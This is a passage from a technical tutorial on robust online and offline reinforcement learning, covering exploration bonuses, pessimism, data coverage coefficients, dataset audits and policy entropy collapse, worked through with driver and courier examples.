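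The hard cases cover total variation, KL and chi-square sets. He and colleagues use the definition of total variation that excludes new next states, so in all three sets the worst model reaches only states that the nominal model can also reach. These cases therefore lack data coverage even though they have transition support.

To rely on this condition, an engineer has to know the ratio, which depends on the nominal model she is trying to learn. From the July driver's record, she could not tell that her ratio is infinite. Ghosh and colleagues similarly object that nobody has the prior knowledge needed to check either condition. A rough simulator or a few years of accident statistics might at least show which states are likely to cause trouble.

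### Optimism about the worst case

Under these conditions a learner still has to decide which actions to try. Lu and colleagues point out that earlier interactive methods, by Wang and Zou (2021) and by Badrinath and Kalathil (2021), assumed that the learner already had an exploratory policy. Their own algorithm, *OPROVI-TV* (optimistic robust value iteration for total variation sets), has to find its own way around. So does *ORBIT* (online robust Bellman iteration), from He and colleagues. Both repeat the same four steps in every episode:

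1. **Estimate.** For each step, state and action, use the fraction of past trials that led to each next state as the estimate of the nominal model.
2. **Robust backup.** Work backwards from the last step, using the dual formula to compute the worst case around the estimated model.
3. **Bonus.** Add an amount that shrinks as the number of trials n grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√n, and cap the total at the largest value possible.
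4. **Greedy action.** In every state choose the action with the highest total, run that policy for one episode in the training environment, and add the new transitions to the record.

The bonus is large enough that, with high probability, the estimated value plus the bonus is never below the true robust value. An action can therefore look good either because it is good or because the learner has rarely tried it. In the second case, trying the action provides more data, and the bonus shrinks.

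Suppose the bonus is 10/√n, where n is the number of times the learner has tried an action. The learner has tried one action 400 times and estimates its robust value at 5.0. It has tried another 25 times and estimates its value at 4.6. Adding the bonuses gives 5.5 and 6.6, so it takes the second action. If the estimates don't change, it keeps taking the second action until it has tried it about 124 times, when that action's total falls below 5.5 and the learner returns to the first.

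Within each episode, the policy takes a single action in each state, except perhaps when actions tie. Exploration comes from changes in the policy between episodes, so full policy support isn't necessary. But a bonus can guide the learner only to states it can reach. In the two-state example, no action in the good state leads to the other state, so the recovery actions there keep their maximum bonus forever.

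The two algorithms differ mainly in the bonus. OPROVI-TV also computes a pessimistic estimate, and uses the gap between the two estimates to judge how uncertain the later steps are. This permits a smaller bonus and a better bound. ORBIT uses a simpler formula based on the number of trials. For total variation it is

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{2S^{2}\ln(12SAH^{2}K^{2}/\delta)}{n}}+\frac1K$$

where δ is the permitted chance of failure. In a problem with five states, five actions and three steps, with a million episodes and δ = 0.05, this bonus falls below 1 only after about 69,000 trials. The total reward in such a problem is at most 3, so the bonus dominates for a long time.

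The resulting regret bounds below again omit constants and logarithmic factors. C is the supremal visitation ratio, and p_min is a lower bound on the non-zero nominal probabilities.

| Algorithm | Distance | Condition | Main term of the regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPROVI-TV | Total variation | Vanishing minimal value | √(min{H, 1/ρ} H²SAK) |
| ORBIT | Total variation | Bounded C | √(C S³AH⁴K) |
| ORBIT | Chi-square | Bounded C | (1 + √ρ) √(C S³AH⁴K) |
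| ORBIT | KL | Bounded C, known p_min | (1 + H√S/(ρ p_min)) √(C SAH²K) |

The first row means that OPROVI-TV finds a policy within ε of the best after about min{H, 1/ρ}H²SA/ε² episodes. This bound has the same form as the one Shi and colleagues obtained with a simulator, so under this condition learning by interaction needs little more data. When the radius is zero, the bound also matches the best possible one for ordinary reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues extend the method to games against an opponent who adapts between episodes, and again prove regret of order √K under a similar condition.

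ORBIT has a wider scope, but its bounds have extra factors of S and H. Its total variation bound doesn't explicitly include the radius, but a larger radius gives the adversary more freedom and so tends to raise C.

He and colleagues also analyse a version that penalises the adversary by β for each unit of distance. With a KL penalty they no longer need p_min, but the bound contains the factor βe^(H/β). For a ten-step problem this factor is about 27 when β is 10 and about 22,000 when β is 1, so the guarantee gets much worse as the penalty decreases.

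Their experiments are small. In the first, with six states, ten actions and three steps, they made a critical part of the problem harder to reach, which raised C. The learned policy then fell further behind the best one, consistent with the theory. In the second, with five states and five actions, they trained robust and ordinary policies in one environment and tested them in increasingly perturbed versions of it. The ordinary policy's reward dropped steeply, and all the robust policies did better than the ordinary one once the perturbation exceeded 0.6.

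That is a large perturbation, and the result is no reason to expect every robust policy to do better after a mild change. On FrozenLake, the grid of slippery tiles, the robust policies did better in most test environments but not all.

### A claim to need no further condition

Ghosh and colleagues claim to avoid both kinds of condition. Their algorithm, also called ORVIT, follows the same four steps for chi-square and KL sets. For chi-square sets, they state a regret of order √(H⁴(1 + ρ)SAK), with no visitation ratio and no fail-states. A longer version, *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025), explains why they leave out total variation. They argue that rarely visited states can become critical under total variation, but not under chi-square or KL sets.

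The conflict is with the exponential hard cases of He and colleagues, which include both the chi-square and KL distances. The theorem of Lu and colleagues does not directly conflict, because its two-state example is harmless under chi-square and KL sets, which never let the adversary reach the bad state.

Ghosh and colleagues' argument is reasonable for a single step, because an adversary with a chi-square radius of 1 can raise a probability of one in a million only to about one in a thousand. But the adversary acts at every step, and a sequence of modest changes can make the agent certain to reach a very rare state.

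Suppose an agent moves through a corridor of 100 steps. At each step it leaves for a safe state worth 1 with probability one half, and otherwise moves on. At the end it chooses between two actions, one that earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and one that does so with probability 0.3, but the learner doesn't know which is which. Changing a probability from one half to 1 gives a chi-square distance of exactly 1. If the uncertainty set has that radius, then in the worst model the agent always reaches the end of the corridor, where the two actions' chances of success fall to 0.4 and 0.

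A learner that has never seen the end of the corridor loses at least 0.2 per episode in one of the two cases, and in training it reaches the end only about once in 10³⁰ episodes. Ghosh and colleagues state a sample bound of H⁵(1 + ρ)SA/ε², which is roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ samples for a policy within 0.1 of the best. Constants and logarithms can't explain the difference, because each extra toss doubles the number of episodes needed but raises the bound by only about 6 percent. The chi-square bound therefore can't hold for every problem without some condition on how often training reaches the states that matter. In the corridor, the visitation ratio is at least 2¹⁰⁰, a case that He and colleagues exclude.

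The KL result doesn't have this problem, because its sample bound contains the factor e^(2H²). This factor is more than large enough to cover the corridor, but it already reaches about 7 × 10⁸⁶ at a horizon of ten steps. The result also assumes a lower limit on the non-zero nominal probabilities. Ghosh and colleagues regard the exponential factor as a feature of KL sets rather than a weakness of their proof. The corridor partly supports this view, since it shows that some exponential factor is unavoidable.

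The experiments are more encouraging. On FrozenLake and the gambler's problem, with radii of 0.05 for chi-square and 0.1 for KL, ORVIT had lower robust regret than ORBIT and than UCB-VI, a standard optimistic method without robustness. It also needed fewer episodes to reach a given accuracy. These results, averaged over ten runs, are evidence that ORVIT's bonuses are more efficient on small standard tasks, but they don't show what happens when a decisive state almost never appears in training.

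### When there are too many states to count

All these algorithms keep a count for every state and action, which is impossible for a robot with continuous joint angles. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) instead uses a class of candidate value functions, such as neural networks of a given design. The learner keeps all the candidates that fit its data, picks the one that predicts the highest robust value from the starting state, and runs the corresponding policy for an episode. It then uses the new data to eliminate candidates that don't satisfy the robust Bellman equation closely enough.

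To compute the worst case, the method also learns the best dual variables as a function of the state and action, so it solves a single fitting problem instead of a separate optimisation for every state and action. It requires a function class that contains the robust backup of each of its members, and a second class that can represent the dual variables well.

The amount of data needed depends on the *robust Bellman-Eluder dimension*, which is roughly the length of the longest series of policies in which each policy can expose an error that data from the earlier ones could have missed. If the candidates are very similar, a mistake in one place shows up elsewhere and the dimension is small. The number of states or actions doesn't appear directly in the bounds. For total variation, the sample bound is proportional to H⁵ min{H, 1/ρ}² multiplied by the dimension and by a term for the size of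 the classes.

The paper assumes that the worst model reaches only next states that the nominal model allows, and warns that without this assumption the data needed can be exponential. Total variation sets need an additional assumption, while KL and chi-square sets satisfy the support condition automatically. But the corridor also satisfies it, and seeing the end there still takes 10³⁰ episodes. For a table of values, the dimension is at most of the order of the number of states times the number of actions, about 200 in the corridor, so the stated chi-square bound is again far below 10³⁰. The same objection applies to the paper's KL bound, which has no exponential factor, since a KL radius of 0.7 is enough to turn a fair coin into a certain outcome.

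A candidate can fit the training data almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about the end of the corridor. Function approximation might help if the end resembles states the learner has seen, because what it learned there could carry over. This resemblance is a further assumption, which an engineer may have good reason to make for a robot but not for a bridge collapse.

### Cautious at first and curious later

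An optimistic learner is least cautious in the first episodes, when it has the least data, because its exploration bonuses are then at their largest and can outweigh the robust value estimates. Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, object that such methods don't ensure robust behaviour during learning, even if they eventually find a robust policy. This matters in public health or inventory management, where the learner's early mistakes affect real patients or customers.

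Song and colleagues' learner keeps a posterior distribution over the transition probabilities. For each action, this gives a range of plausible expected values for the next state. The learner uses a *quantile*, the value below which a chosen share α of the posterior probability lies, whereas an ordinary Bayesian planner might use the average. The learner is pessimistic about what it doesn't know when α is low and optimistic when α is high.

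Suppose the winter driver's beliefs are equivalent to four crossings of the pass and one skid. If she would steer into a skid, the pass is worth about −58 at α = 0.05 and −21 at α = 0.95. The valley is worth −35, so she takes the valley if she is cautious (α = 0.05) and the pass if she is optimistic (α = 0.95). Once her beliefs are equivalent to forty crossings and four skids, the pass is worth about −31 and −22 at the same two quantiles, and she takes it either way. The gap between the quantiles shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the amount of data.

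A driver who kept α at 0.05 from the start would always take the valley and never collect those crossings. The algorithm therefore begins with low quantiles and raises them over time, particularly for states and actions it has rarely tried. It runs in stretches of random length. At the start of each stretch, it updates the posterior and the quantiles, then solves the resulting planning problem for a policy, which it follows until the next update.

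Song and colleagues prove that the *Bayesian regret*, which averages over problems drawn from the prior, grows at most like √T in the number of steps T, up to logarithmic factors. The bound holds whether regret is measured against the best policy in the true environment or against a robust benchmark based on the posterior. In their experiments, the method performed well in one environment that needed sustained exploration and in another where exploratory mistakes were heavily penalized.

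Its aim differs from that of OPROVI-TV and ORBIT. Song and colleagues want the learner to find the best policy for the environment it is acting in, and to behave cautiously while it learns. This caution is a response to limited data and fades as data accumulate, so it would not lead a driver who had made many July crossings to prepare for ice.

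## Learning from fixed data without leaving its support

ORBIT and the other interactive learners could choose what to try next, but a hospital that wants to improve its treatments using ten years of records usually can't experiment on patients to fill gaps in the data. *Offline reinforcement learning* computes a policy from a fixed dataset like these records. The *behaviour policy* is the policy that produced the data, such as the doctors' past habits.

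### Why missing actions look attractive

Methods based on Q-learning estimate the value of an action partly from the highest action value in the next state. If the dataset lacks some actions in that state, a neural network still produces a value for each of them by extrapolating from recorded actions. Some of these estimates are too high and others too low, and the maximum tends to pick one that is too high.

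Suppose ten unrecorded actions each have a true value of 5, and the network's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates is then about 6.5 on average. The excess of 1.5 carries into the estimate for the previous state, where taking another maximum adds more. If every state is like this and the discount factor is 0.9, the estimates end up about 15 too high. Kumar, Tucker and Fu (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, call this *bootstrapping error* and identify it as a key source of instability. An interactive learner corrects the error by trying the overrated action and receiving less reward than predicted, but an offline learner can't try the action.

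The early remedies kept the policy near the recorded actions. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) introduced batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which uses a second network to generate actions like those in the data and chooses among them. Kumar and colleagues' method, BEAR, restricts the actions the learner may use in its backups. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) compared methods on several Atari games, using data from a single behaviour policy. The existing algorithms did worse than the policy that collected the data, and a new version of BCQ did best.

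These methods approximate a *support constraint*, which forbids any action that the behaviour policy never takes in the same state. The constraint prevents the error because the maximum then covers only actions whose values the learner can estimate from data.

### Support, frequencies and penalties

A learner can also stay close to how often each action appears in the data, or lower the value of actions with few records. The courier's choice of routes shows how much the three approaches can differ. Suppose she has records of 10,000 trips, with 9,800 by the short route, 200 by the long route and none through a new tunnel. The total variation radius is 0.2, the adversary may use only the nominal next states, and she knows the long route can't fail. The robust values are 7.5 for the short route and 8 for the long one. A neural network extrapolates a value of 12 for the tunnel.

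| Rule | Choice | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | Tunnel | Unknown |
| Use only recorded actions | Long route | 8 |
| Stay close to the recorded frequencies | Short route 97%, long route 3% | 7.52 |
| Subtract 10/√n after n trials | Short route | 7.5 |

The third rule subtracts 1 from the policy's score for each unit of KL divergence from the behaviour policy. Under the best policy for this rule, the probability of each route is proportional to its recorded frequency times the exponential of its value, so the long route's rarity outweighs its higher value. The last rule subtracts a separate penalty from each route's value, which gives the long route 8 − 0.71 = 7.29 and the short route 7.5 − 0.10 = 7.40. With about 280 long trips in the data instead of 200, the long route would score higher.

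Staying close to the frequencies therefore restricts the learner more than avoiding unknown actions requires, and it can also be less reliable at avoiding them. *Constrained Latent Action Policies for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a divergence penalty restricts the policy's shape inside the support without strictly keeping the policy there. The KL penalty in the example does exclude the tunnel, because it uses a table of exact frequencies. With continuous actions, however, an estimated density is usually positive everywhere, so the penalty on an unrecorded action is finite, and a large enough overestimate of that action's value can outweigh the penalty.

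Later methods tried to enforce the support constraint more directly. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimates the density of the recorded actions and penalises the policy for choosing actions where that density is low. InAC, as described in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026), weights recorded actions by their value and divides out how often each one was recorded. At the same strength as the KL penalty above, InAC would take the long route on 62 percent of trips rather than 3 percent.

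Practitioners also have to decide how rare an action must be to count as missing. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets a minimum density and lets the policy choose freely among the actions that meet it. If the courier's software ignored actions taken less than 5 percent of the time, it would discard the long route despite having 200 records of it.

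*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) names two widely used families: Conservative Q-Learning, which lowers the values of actions outside the data, and behaviour-regularised actor-critic methods, which penalise departures from the behaviour policy. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says the support constraint is generally considered the least restrictive for offline learning. It also describes a stricter *sample constraint*, under which the learner computes its targets only from actions in the dataset and learns its policy by imitating those actions, giving more weight to the better ones.

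### When the data lack the hedge

If all 10,000 trips used the short route, a support constraint removes the long route along with the tunnel. The best available guarantee is then 7.5 instead of 8, and more data from short trips can't raise it. This will often happen in robust learning, because people who collect data under ordinary conditions have little reason to take an action that helps only under bad conditions. *A Tutorial* (2025) gives the example of driving data, which cover only what the human drivers did.

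Planned data collection can record the hedge with little loss of reward. Taking the long route on 2 percent of 10,000 trips gives 200 samples. Each of those trips earns 1.5 less than the short route on average, which reduces the total reward by 300 out of an expected 95,000.

But 200 successful trips on the long route are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 1.5 percent. At that rate, the long route's worst case is about 6.3, below that of the short route.

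### Pessimism about the data and about the world

Lowering the value of poorly recorded actions is an example of *pessimism*. A pessimistic offline learner subtracts the margin for uncertainty that the optimistic learners OPROVI-TV and ORBIT add. In the earlier example with 400 trials of one action and 25 of another, the optimistic learner chose the second action. After subtracting the margins, a pessimistic learner values the actions at 4.5 and 2.6, so it chooses the first.

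Pessimism also reduces how much the data must cover. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that a learner without pessimism needs good data on every policy it might choose, because a badly estimated policy could look best. A pessimistic learner can compete with any single policy that the data cover well.

This caution can lead to a poor policy. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) constructs a problem with two possible models that favour opposite actions, and a dataset skewed towards one action. The best policy for the worse of the two models can stay far from the best policy for the true one. The paper's Bayesian alternative averages over plausible models. This accounts for uncertainty from limited data, but does not by itself prepare the learner for dynamics that change after data collection ends.

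A robust offline learner has to allow for both problems. It doesn't know the nominal model exactly, and the deployment environment may differ from that model. Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, handle each with its own worst case. Their algorithm, P2MPO (doubly pessimistic model-based policy optimization), works as follows:

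1. Fit the transition model that makes the recorded transitions most likely.
2. Form a confidence region of all models that predict nearly the same transitions as the fitted one for the recorded states and actions. The region gets smaller as the number of episodes grows.
3. Around every model in the region, form the uncertainty set for changed dynamics.
4. Find each policy's lowest value over all these sets, and choose the policy for which it is highest.

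In symbols, with 𝒫̂ for the confidence region and U(P) for the uncertainty set around a model P, step 4 is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\hat{\mathcal P}}\;\min_{\tilde P\in U(P)}\;V^{\pi}_{\tilde P}(s_1)$$

Suppose the courier finds the bridge closed on 20 of 400 trips. Her estimate is 0.05, with a margin of about 0.02 at 95 percent confidence. Minimizing value over the region raises the closure probability to 0.07, and minimizing over changed dynamics raises it to 0.27, so the short route is worth 7.3. After 40,000 trips with the same closure rate, the margin is about 0.002 and the value rises to 7.48. The value never exceeds 7.5 because more past data doesn't reduce the 0.2 allowance for future change.

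The confidence region limits the average squared difference over all records, so it is loose for rare actions. If an action appears in 1 percent of the records, its transition probabilities can differ from the fitted ones ten times as much as if it appeared in every record. For an action with no records, the region allows any transition probabilities. The guarantee for P2MPO covers the amount of data but not the computation, which may be hard because step 4 searches over every policy and two layers of models.

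Shi and Chi (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, give a method that needs only one backward pass. It applies to KL sets and a finite number of states. Transitions from the same episode aren't independent, so the method first splits the episodes into halves and uses the counts in one half to decide how many transitions to draw from the other. It then estimates the nominal model and runs robust value iteration with the KL dual formula. From each action value it subtracts a penalty

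$$b(s,a)=\min\left\{c\,\frac{H}{\rho}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(KHS/\delta)}{\hat p_{\min}(s,a)\,N(s,a)}},\;H\right\}$$

where c is a constant, K the number of episodes, N(s,a) the number of recorded trials at that step and p̂_min the smallest positive frequency among the observed next states. Values below zero become zero, and in each state the policy takes the action with the highest result.

An action without records has a penalty of H, the largest total reward possible, so its value is zero. The method therefore acts as a support constraint without a separate rule, and it too would reject a long route that nobody had recorded. The smallest frequency appears because a KL adversary can make rare events much more likely. With a radius of 0.14, it can raise a failure probability from 0.001 to about 0.05, so a failure that the data missed by chance can change the robust value considerably.

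The more recent *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) also plans for the worst of a set of plausible models in the offline setting, and it gives less weight to actions whose long-term results depend heavily on model errors. How the engineer builds the set determines whether such a method protects against changed dynamics as well as limited data.

### What the data have to cover

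Both double-pessimism guarantees compare the learned policy with the best robust policy, written π*, and both require the data to cover the states and actions that π* meets. Write d^b(s,a) for the probability that state s and action a occur at a given step in the data, and d^P(s,a) for the same probability when π* runs under model P. Blanchet and colleagues define the *robust partial coverage coefficient* as

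$$C=\sup_{h,\;P\in U(P^\circ)}\;\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^b_h}\left[\left(\frac{d^{P}_h(s,a)}{d^{b}_h(s,a)}\right)^2\right]$$

and Shi and Chi define the *robust single-policy clipped concentrability coefficient* as

$$C_{\mathrm{rob}}=\max_{h,\,s,\,a,\;P\in U(P^\circ)}\;\frac{\min\{d^{P}_h(s,a),\,1/S\}}{d^{b}_h(s,a)}$$

These coefficients concern only the best robust policy, π*, unlike the supremal visitation ratio from online learning, which covers every policy. They still cover every model in the uncertainty set, because the adversary can send π* to states it seldom reaches under the nominal model.

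Data collected by π* itself may therefore be inadequate. Suppose that at some step π* reaches a bad state with probability 0.001 under the nominal model and 0.101 under the worst one. The squared-ratio coefficient for these data is 1 in ordinary offline learning, where they match the target distribution exactly, but about 11 at that step in robust learning. The largest ratio is 101, though in a problem with 100 states, capping the worst-case probability at 1/S reduces it to 10.

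If the nominal probability of the bad state is zero, both coefficients are infinite whenever the uncertainty set includes a model in which π* reaches it. As in the two-state example, no behaviour policy can reach the bad state from the usual starting state under the nominal model. A fixed dataset can still cover the bad state if some episodes start there, and Shi and Chi allow this by letting the data have a different starting distribution from deployment. The driving instructor who forces skids on a wet track produces this kind of data.

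The amounts of data below are in episodes and omit constants and logarithmic factors. C is a coefficient specific to each method, and P_min is the smallest positive nominal transition probability under the best robust policy.

| Result | Distance | Episodes for error ε |
|---|---|---|
| P2MPO, sufficient | Total variation | C H⁴S²A/ε² |
| P2MPO, sufficient | KL | C H⁴S²A e^(2H/λ)/(ρ²ε²) |
| Shi and Chi, sufficient | KL | C H⁴S/(P_min ρ²ε²) |
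| Shi and Chi, necessary, ρ at most 1/(20H) | KL | C H³S/ε² |
| Shi and Chi, necessary, ρ near ln(1/P_min) | KL | C H²S/(P_min ρ²ε²) |

In every row, doubling the coefficient doubles the data. The constant λ comes from an additional assumption that P2MPO needs for KL sets. Shi and Chi's method avoids the exponential factor but needs enough episodes for even the rarest recorded transitions to appear. P2MPO has a wider scope because it also covers neural network models and states made up of many components. If a state has ten components with ten values each, and each component depends on two others, the data requirement grows with about 10,000 combinations instead of 10 billion states.

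The KL bounds are far above what ordinary offline learning needs. For discounted problems, *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) gives the best possible ordinary rate as SC/((1 − γ)³ε²), while Shi and Chi's robust bound is SC/(P_min ρ²(1 − γ)⁴ε²). With an effective horizon of ten steps, P_min = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the robust bound is 100,000 times as large, even if the coefficients C are equal. Part of that gap must come from the proof, because the bound becomes infinite as ρ approaches zero, even though the robust problem then becomes an ordinary one. The bound is close to the best possible only at radii so large that the adversary can make a one-in-ten-thousand transition happen about half the time.

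The entropic risk in that paper's title has the same form as the KL penalty formula, −β ln E[e^(−V/β)], applied at every step. The paper therefore extends pessimistic offline learning to an adversary who is penalized for each departure from the nominal model. According to the paper, the usual proofs don't carry over because they rely on expected values being linear.

With function approximation, coverage alone isn't enough for efficient learning. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* proves that learning can require too much data even when the data cover a good policy and the function class both contains the optimal action values and is closed under Bellman backups. Ordinary offline learning is the robust problem with an uncertainty radius of zero, so robust methods can't avoid this limit in general.

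### Combining old data with new

Some learners have a fixed dataset and can also collect a little new experience. *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data* (2024) combines the two to make up for states and actions missing from the dataset. He and colleagues describe its theory for this case as using a total variation penalty and assuming fail-states, so states that training never reaches remain a problem even with the new experience.

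The old records may also come from a different environment. *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (2026) notes that earlier theory usually required the old and new data to share the same transition probabilities, or assumed that any difference was large enough to detect. A small shift is harder to handle because the learner may wrongly pool the two sources. The paper's framework allows general shifts. *WOMBET* (2026), a practical method for robots and similar systems, trains on a mixture of old and new transitions and subtracts an uncertainty penalty only from the old ones. Both methods are designed to perform well in the environment that supplies the new data, not to protect against further changes.

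### Auditing a dataset

Nobody can compute the coverage coefficients exactly, because they depend on the unknown best robust policy. An engineer can instead test whether the data support a particular candidate policy. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, proposes such a test. The engineer runs the candidate in a learned model and trains a classifier to tell the resulting states and actions from the recorded ones. The classifier gives each record a weight w, an estimate of how much more often the candidate would produce it than the behaviour policy did. The *effective sample size* is then

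$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The data must meet three conditions to pass. At every step, the effective sample size must be at least 200 and the 99th percentile of the weights must be at most 30. The third condition uses *leverage scores* to check that no direction in the model's features depends on just a few records. Steier presents these thresholds as practical defaults to adjust to the stakes.

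Evaluating a policy that always takes the long route on the courier's 9,800 short and 200 long trips gives each long trip a weight of 50 and each short trip a weight of zero. The effective sample size is 200, which passes, but the 99th percentile of the weights is 50, which fails. About 140 more long trips would bring that percentile down to 30.

A robust learner should check the data by running the candidate in the worst models of her uncertainty set as well as in the estimated nominal model, because it may reach different states in them. Summary statistics can still hide a gap in the data. In the example with a bad state of nominal probability 0.001, 10,000 episodes contain about ten visits to that state. Under the worst model, each of those ten records has a weight of 101 and each of the others about 0.9. The effective sample size is roughly 900 and the 99th percentile of the weights is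 0.9, so the data pass both tests with only ten records of the state where recovery matters. She therefore also has to count the records for each state and action that the candidate would use under a bad model.

Simpler checks can find other faults. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) counted the distinct state-action pairs in a dataset and found that, on scheduling problems, this breadth mattered more than the quality of the recorded solutions. It attributes the result to features of scheduling, such as rewards that match the goal at every step, so the result may not hold elsewhere. The count also ignores how many times each pair was recorded. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, suggests measuring how far each proposed action lies from the nearest recorded ones, preferably in similar states. It adds that, after training, very high predicted values with poor results point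 to extrapolation error, while a policy no better than the behaviour policy suggests that the constraint is too strong.

If the audit fails, the best response is to collect data where the gaps are. Steier gives an illustrative example, not a reported experiment, using a grid of 100 cells. With 5,000 episodes of random behaviour, the effective sample size for a trained policy is 74, and adding 200 episodes near the poorly covered cells raises it to 312. The reasoning is sound because random episodes mostly repeat what the data already contain. To cover states that the nominal environment never produces, the engineer needs a simulator or a way to start episodes in those states.

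If she can't collect new data, she can narrow the claim. In the example with the bad state, reducing the radius from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the coverage coefficient from about 11 to 1.1, so the same records support a guarantee, but only against smaller changes. She can also follow Steier's recommendation and report a range for a policy's value instead of claiming to have found the best policy. The courier with data on only short trips could state that the short route guarantees 7.5 and that she has no evidence about the alternatives.

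The remaining option is to keep using the behaviour policy. Its average reward under the recorded conditions can be calculated from the data without extrapolation, but its robust value still depends on the uncertainty set.

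## Keeping actions in the policy: exploration floors, entropy and reference policies

A courier may have enough data to know that the long route protects her against a closed bridge. But if she keeps training her policy under ordinary conditions, when the bridge is nearly always open, training will gradually remove the long route from the policy because the short one gives a higher reward. The three main ways to prevent this are setting a minimum probability for every action, adding a reward for randomness, and penalising the policy for departing from another policy that already includes the long route.

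### How training removes an action

Policy-gradient methods often give every action in every state an adjustable score θ(s,a). The *softmax* formula makes the action's probability proportional to exp(θ(s,a)). The slope of the expected reward with respect to one score is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d(s)\,\pi(a|s)\,\big[Q(s,a)-V(s)\big]$$

where d(s) is again the share of time that the policy spends in state s, now in the training environment. The term in brackets is the action's *advantage*, the amount by which it beats the policy's average choice.

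The slope is zero if the policy never visits the state or never takes the action, however large the advantage is. The July driver never skids, so training doesn't change what she would do in a skid. Suppose instead that she sometimes skids, and when she does, she steers with probability 0.0001 and otherwise brakes. Steering is worth −60 and braking −200, so steering has an advantage of almost 140, but multiplying this by its probability gives 0.014. If she steered half the time, the advantage would be 70 and the product 35, which is 2,500 times as large.

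This calculation assumes the learner already has an accurate estimate of steering's value. An *on-policy* learner, which learns only from the actions of its current policy, can get this estimate only by steering. It has a 90 percent chance of never steering in 1,000 skids.

*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) shows that chance events early in training can make a learner permanently stop trying other actions. It measures how quickly a method commits to an action it keeps sampling. If the chance of trying another action at sample t is 1/t² from the second sample on, there is a one-half chance that the learner never tries another, even if the action it has settled on is inferior. If the chance falls only as 1/t, the learner will eventually try something else. Softmax policy gradients commit at this slower rate, but trying another action can still take a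 long time. After 1,000 samples of one action, there is an even chance that the next 1,000 will all be the same.

Committing slowly to an action helps a learner find the best policy for its training environment. But the courier's best policy there never takes the long route, so even a learner that works perfectly will stop using that route as a hedge. Ju and Lan (2025) note in *Auto-exploration for online reinforcement learning* that many convergence proofs assume every action keeps a positive probability. This assumption can fail in on-policy learning because the policy may converge to a single action per state.

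The same narrowing occurs when developers train language models by reinforcement learning. They track it with *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, by which time the agent had stopped exploring. According to the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a model with entropy near zero responds little to further training data.

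*ENVS* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer's graphical interface, explains that each loss of entropy makes the next more likely, because the following update uses samples from a narrower policy. Online policy gradients can still raise entropy without an explicit bonus, although the paper claims they can't. If a policy takes the better of two actions only 1 percent of the time and happens to sample it, the update makes the two probabilities more equal and entropy rises. However, such samples become rare as the policy narrows.

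A learner should become more decisive as it improves, so falling entropy isn't always a fault. *Long-MDR* (2026) diagnoses a collapse only when entropy keeps falling and reward has stopped rising. Training then resumes from the last version saved before the collapse, with a larger entropy bonus and smaller updates. This test would not protect a hedge, because the courier's training reward is still rising while the long route disappears.

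### Setting a minimum probability

The simplest remedy is a *probability floor*. With A actions and a mixing weight m, the learner acts according to

$$(1-m)\,\pi(a|s)+\frac{m}{A}$$

With five actions and m = 0.05, every action has a probability of at least 1 percent, so an on-policy learner keeps collecting data on all of them in the states it visits.

The floor also applies to actions that the learner should never take. Suppose one of the five actions is irreversible, such as driving off a ledge, and is available at every step. At 1 percent per step, the chance of taking it at least once in 50 steps is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5 percent. Reducing that chance to 1 percent would require a floor of about one in 5,000. The learner would then need about a million steps to try the action 200 times.

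An engineer can avoid much of this conflict by deciding separately which actions the learner may try and which the deployed policy may take. In a simulator, driving off the ledge only forces a restart. When training on a real robot, she can exclude that action from the exploration floor, and before deployment she can remove the floor entirely.

She should recompute the action values when she removes the floor, because values learned with it include the effects of future random actions. If a robot walks beside the ledge for ten steps, with a 1 percent chance of stepping off at each, it falls 9.6 percent of the time. The learner may therefore choose a long detour that the deployed robot doesn't need.

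A floor can also slow learning. Ju and Lan report that policy-gradient methods with a simple floor need a number of samples proportional to 1/ε⁴ to come within ε of the best policy, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. With a carefully timed schedule of random actions, the number is proportional to 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as much. Ju and Lan achieve the 1/ε² rate without a floor, but they assume that some optimal policy already explores enough. The courier's nominally optimal policy doesn't, since it never takes the long route.

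Floors work less well for sequences of actions. If recovering from a fault takes five particular actions in a row, and the policy takes each with a probability of 1 percent, the learner completes the sequence on average once in ten billion attempts. Neither a floor nor an optimism bonus can take the learner to states that no action reaches in training.

### Rewarding random actions

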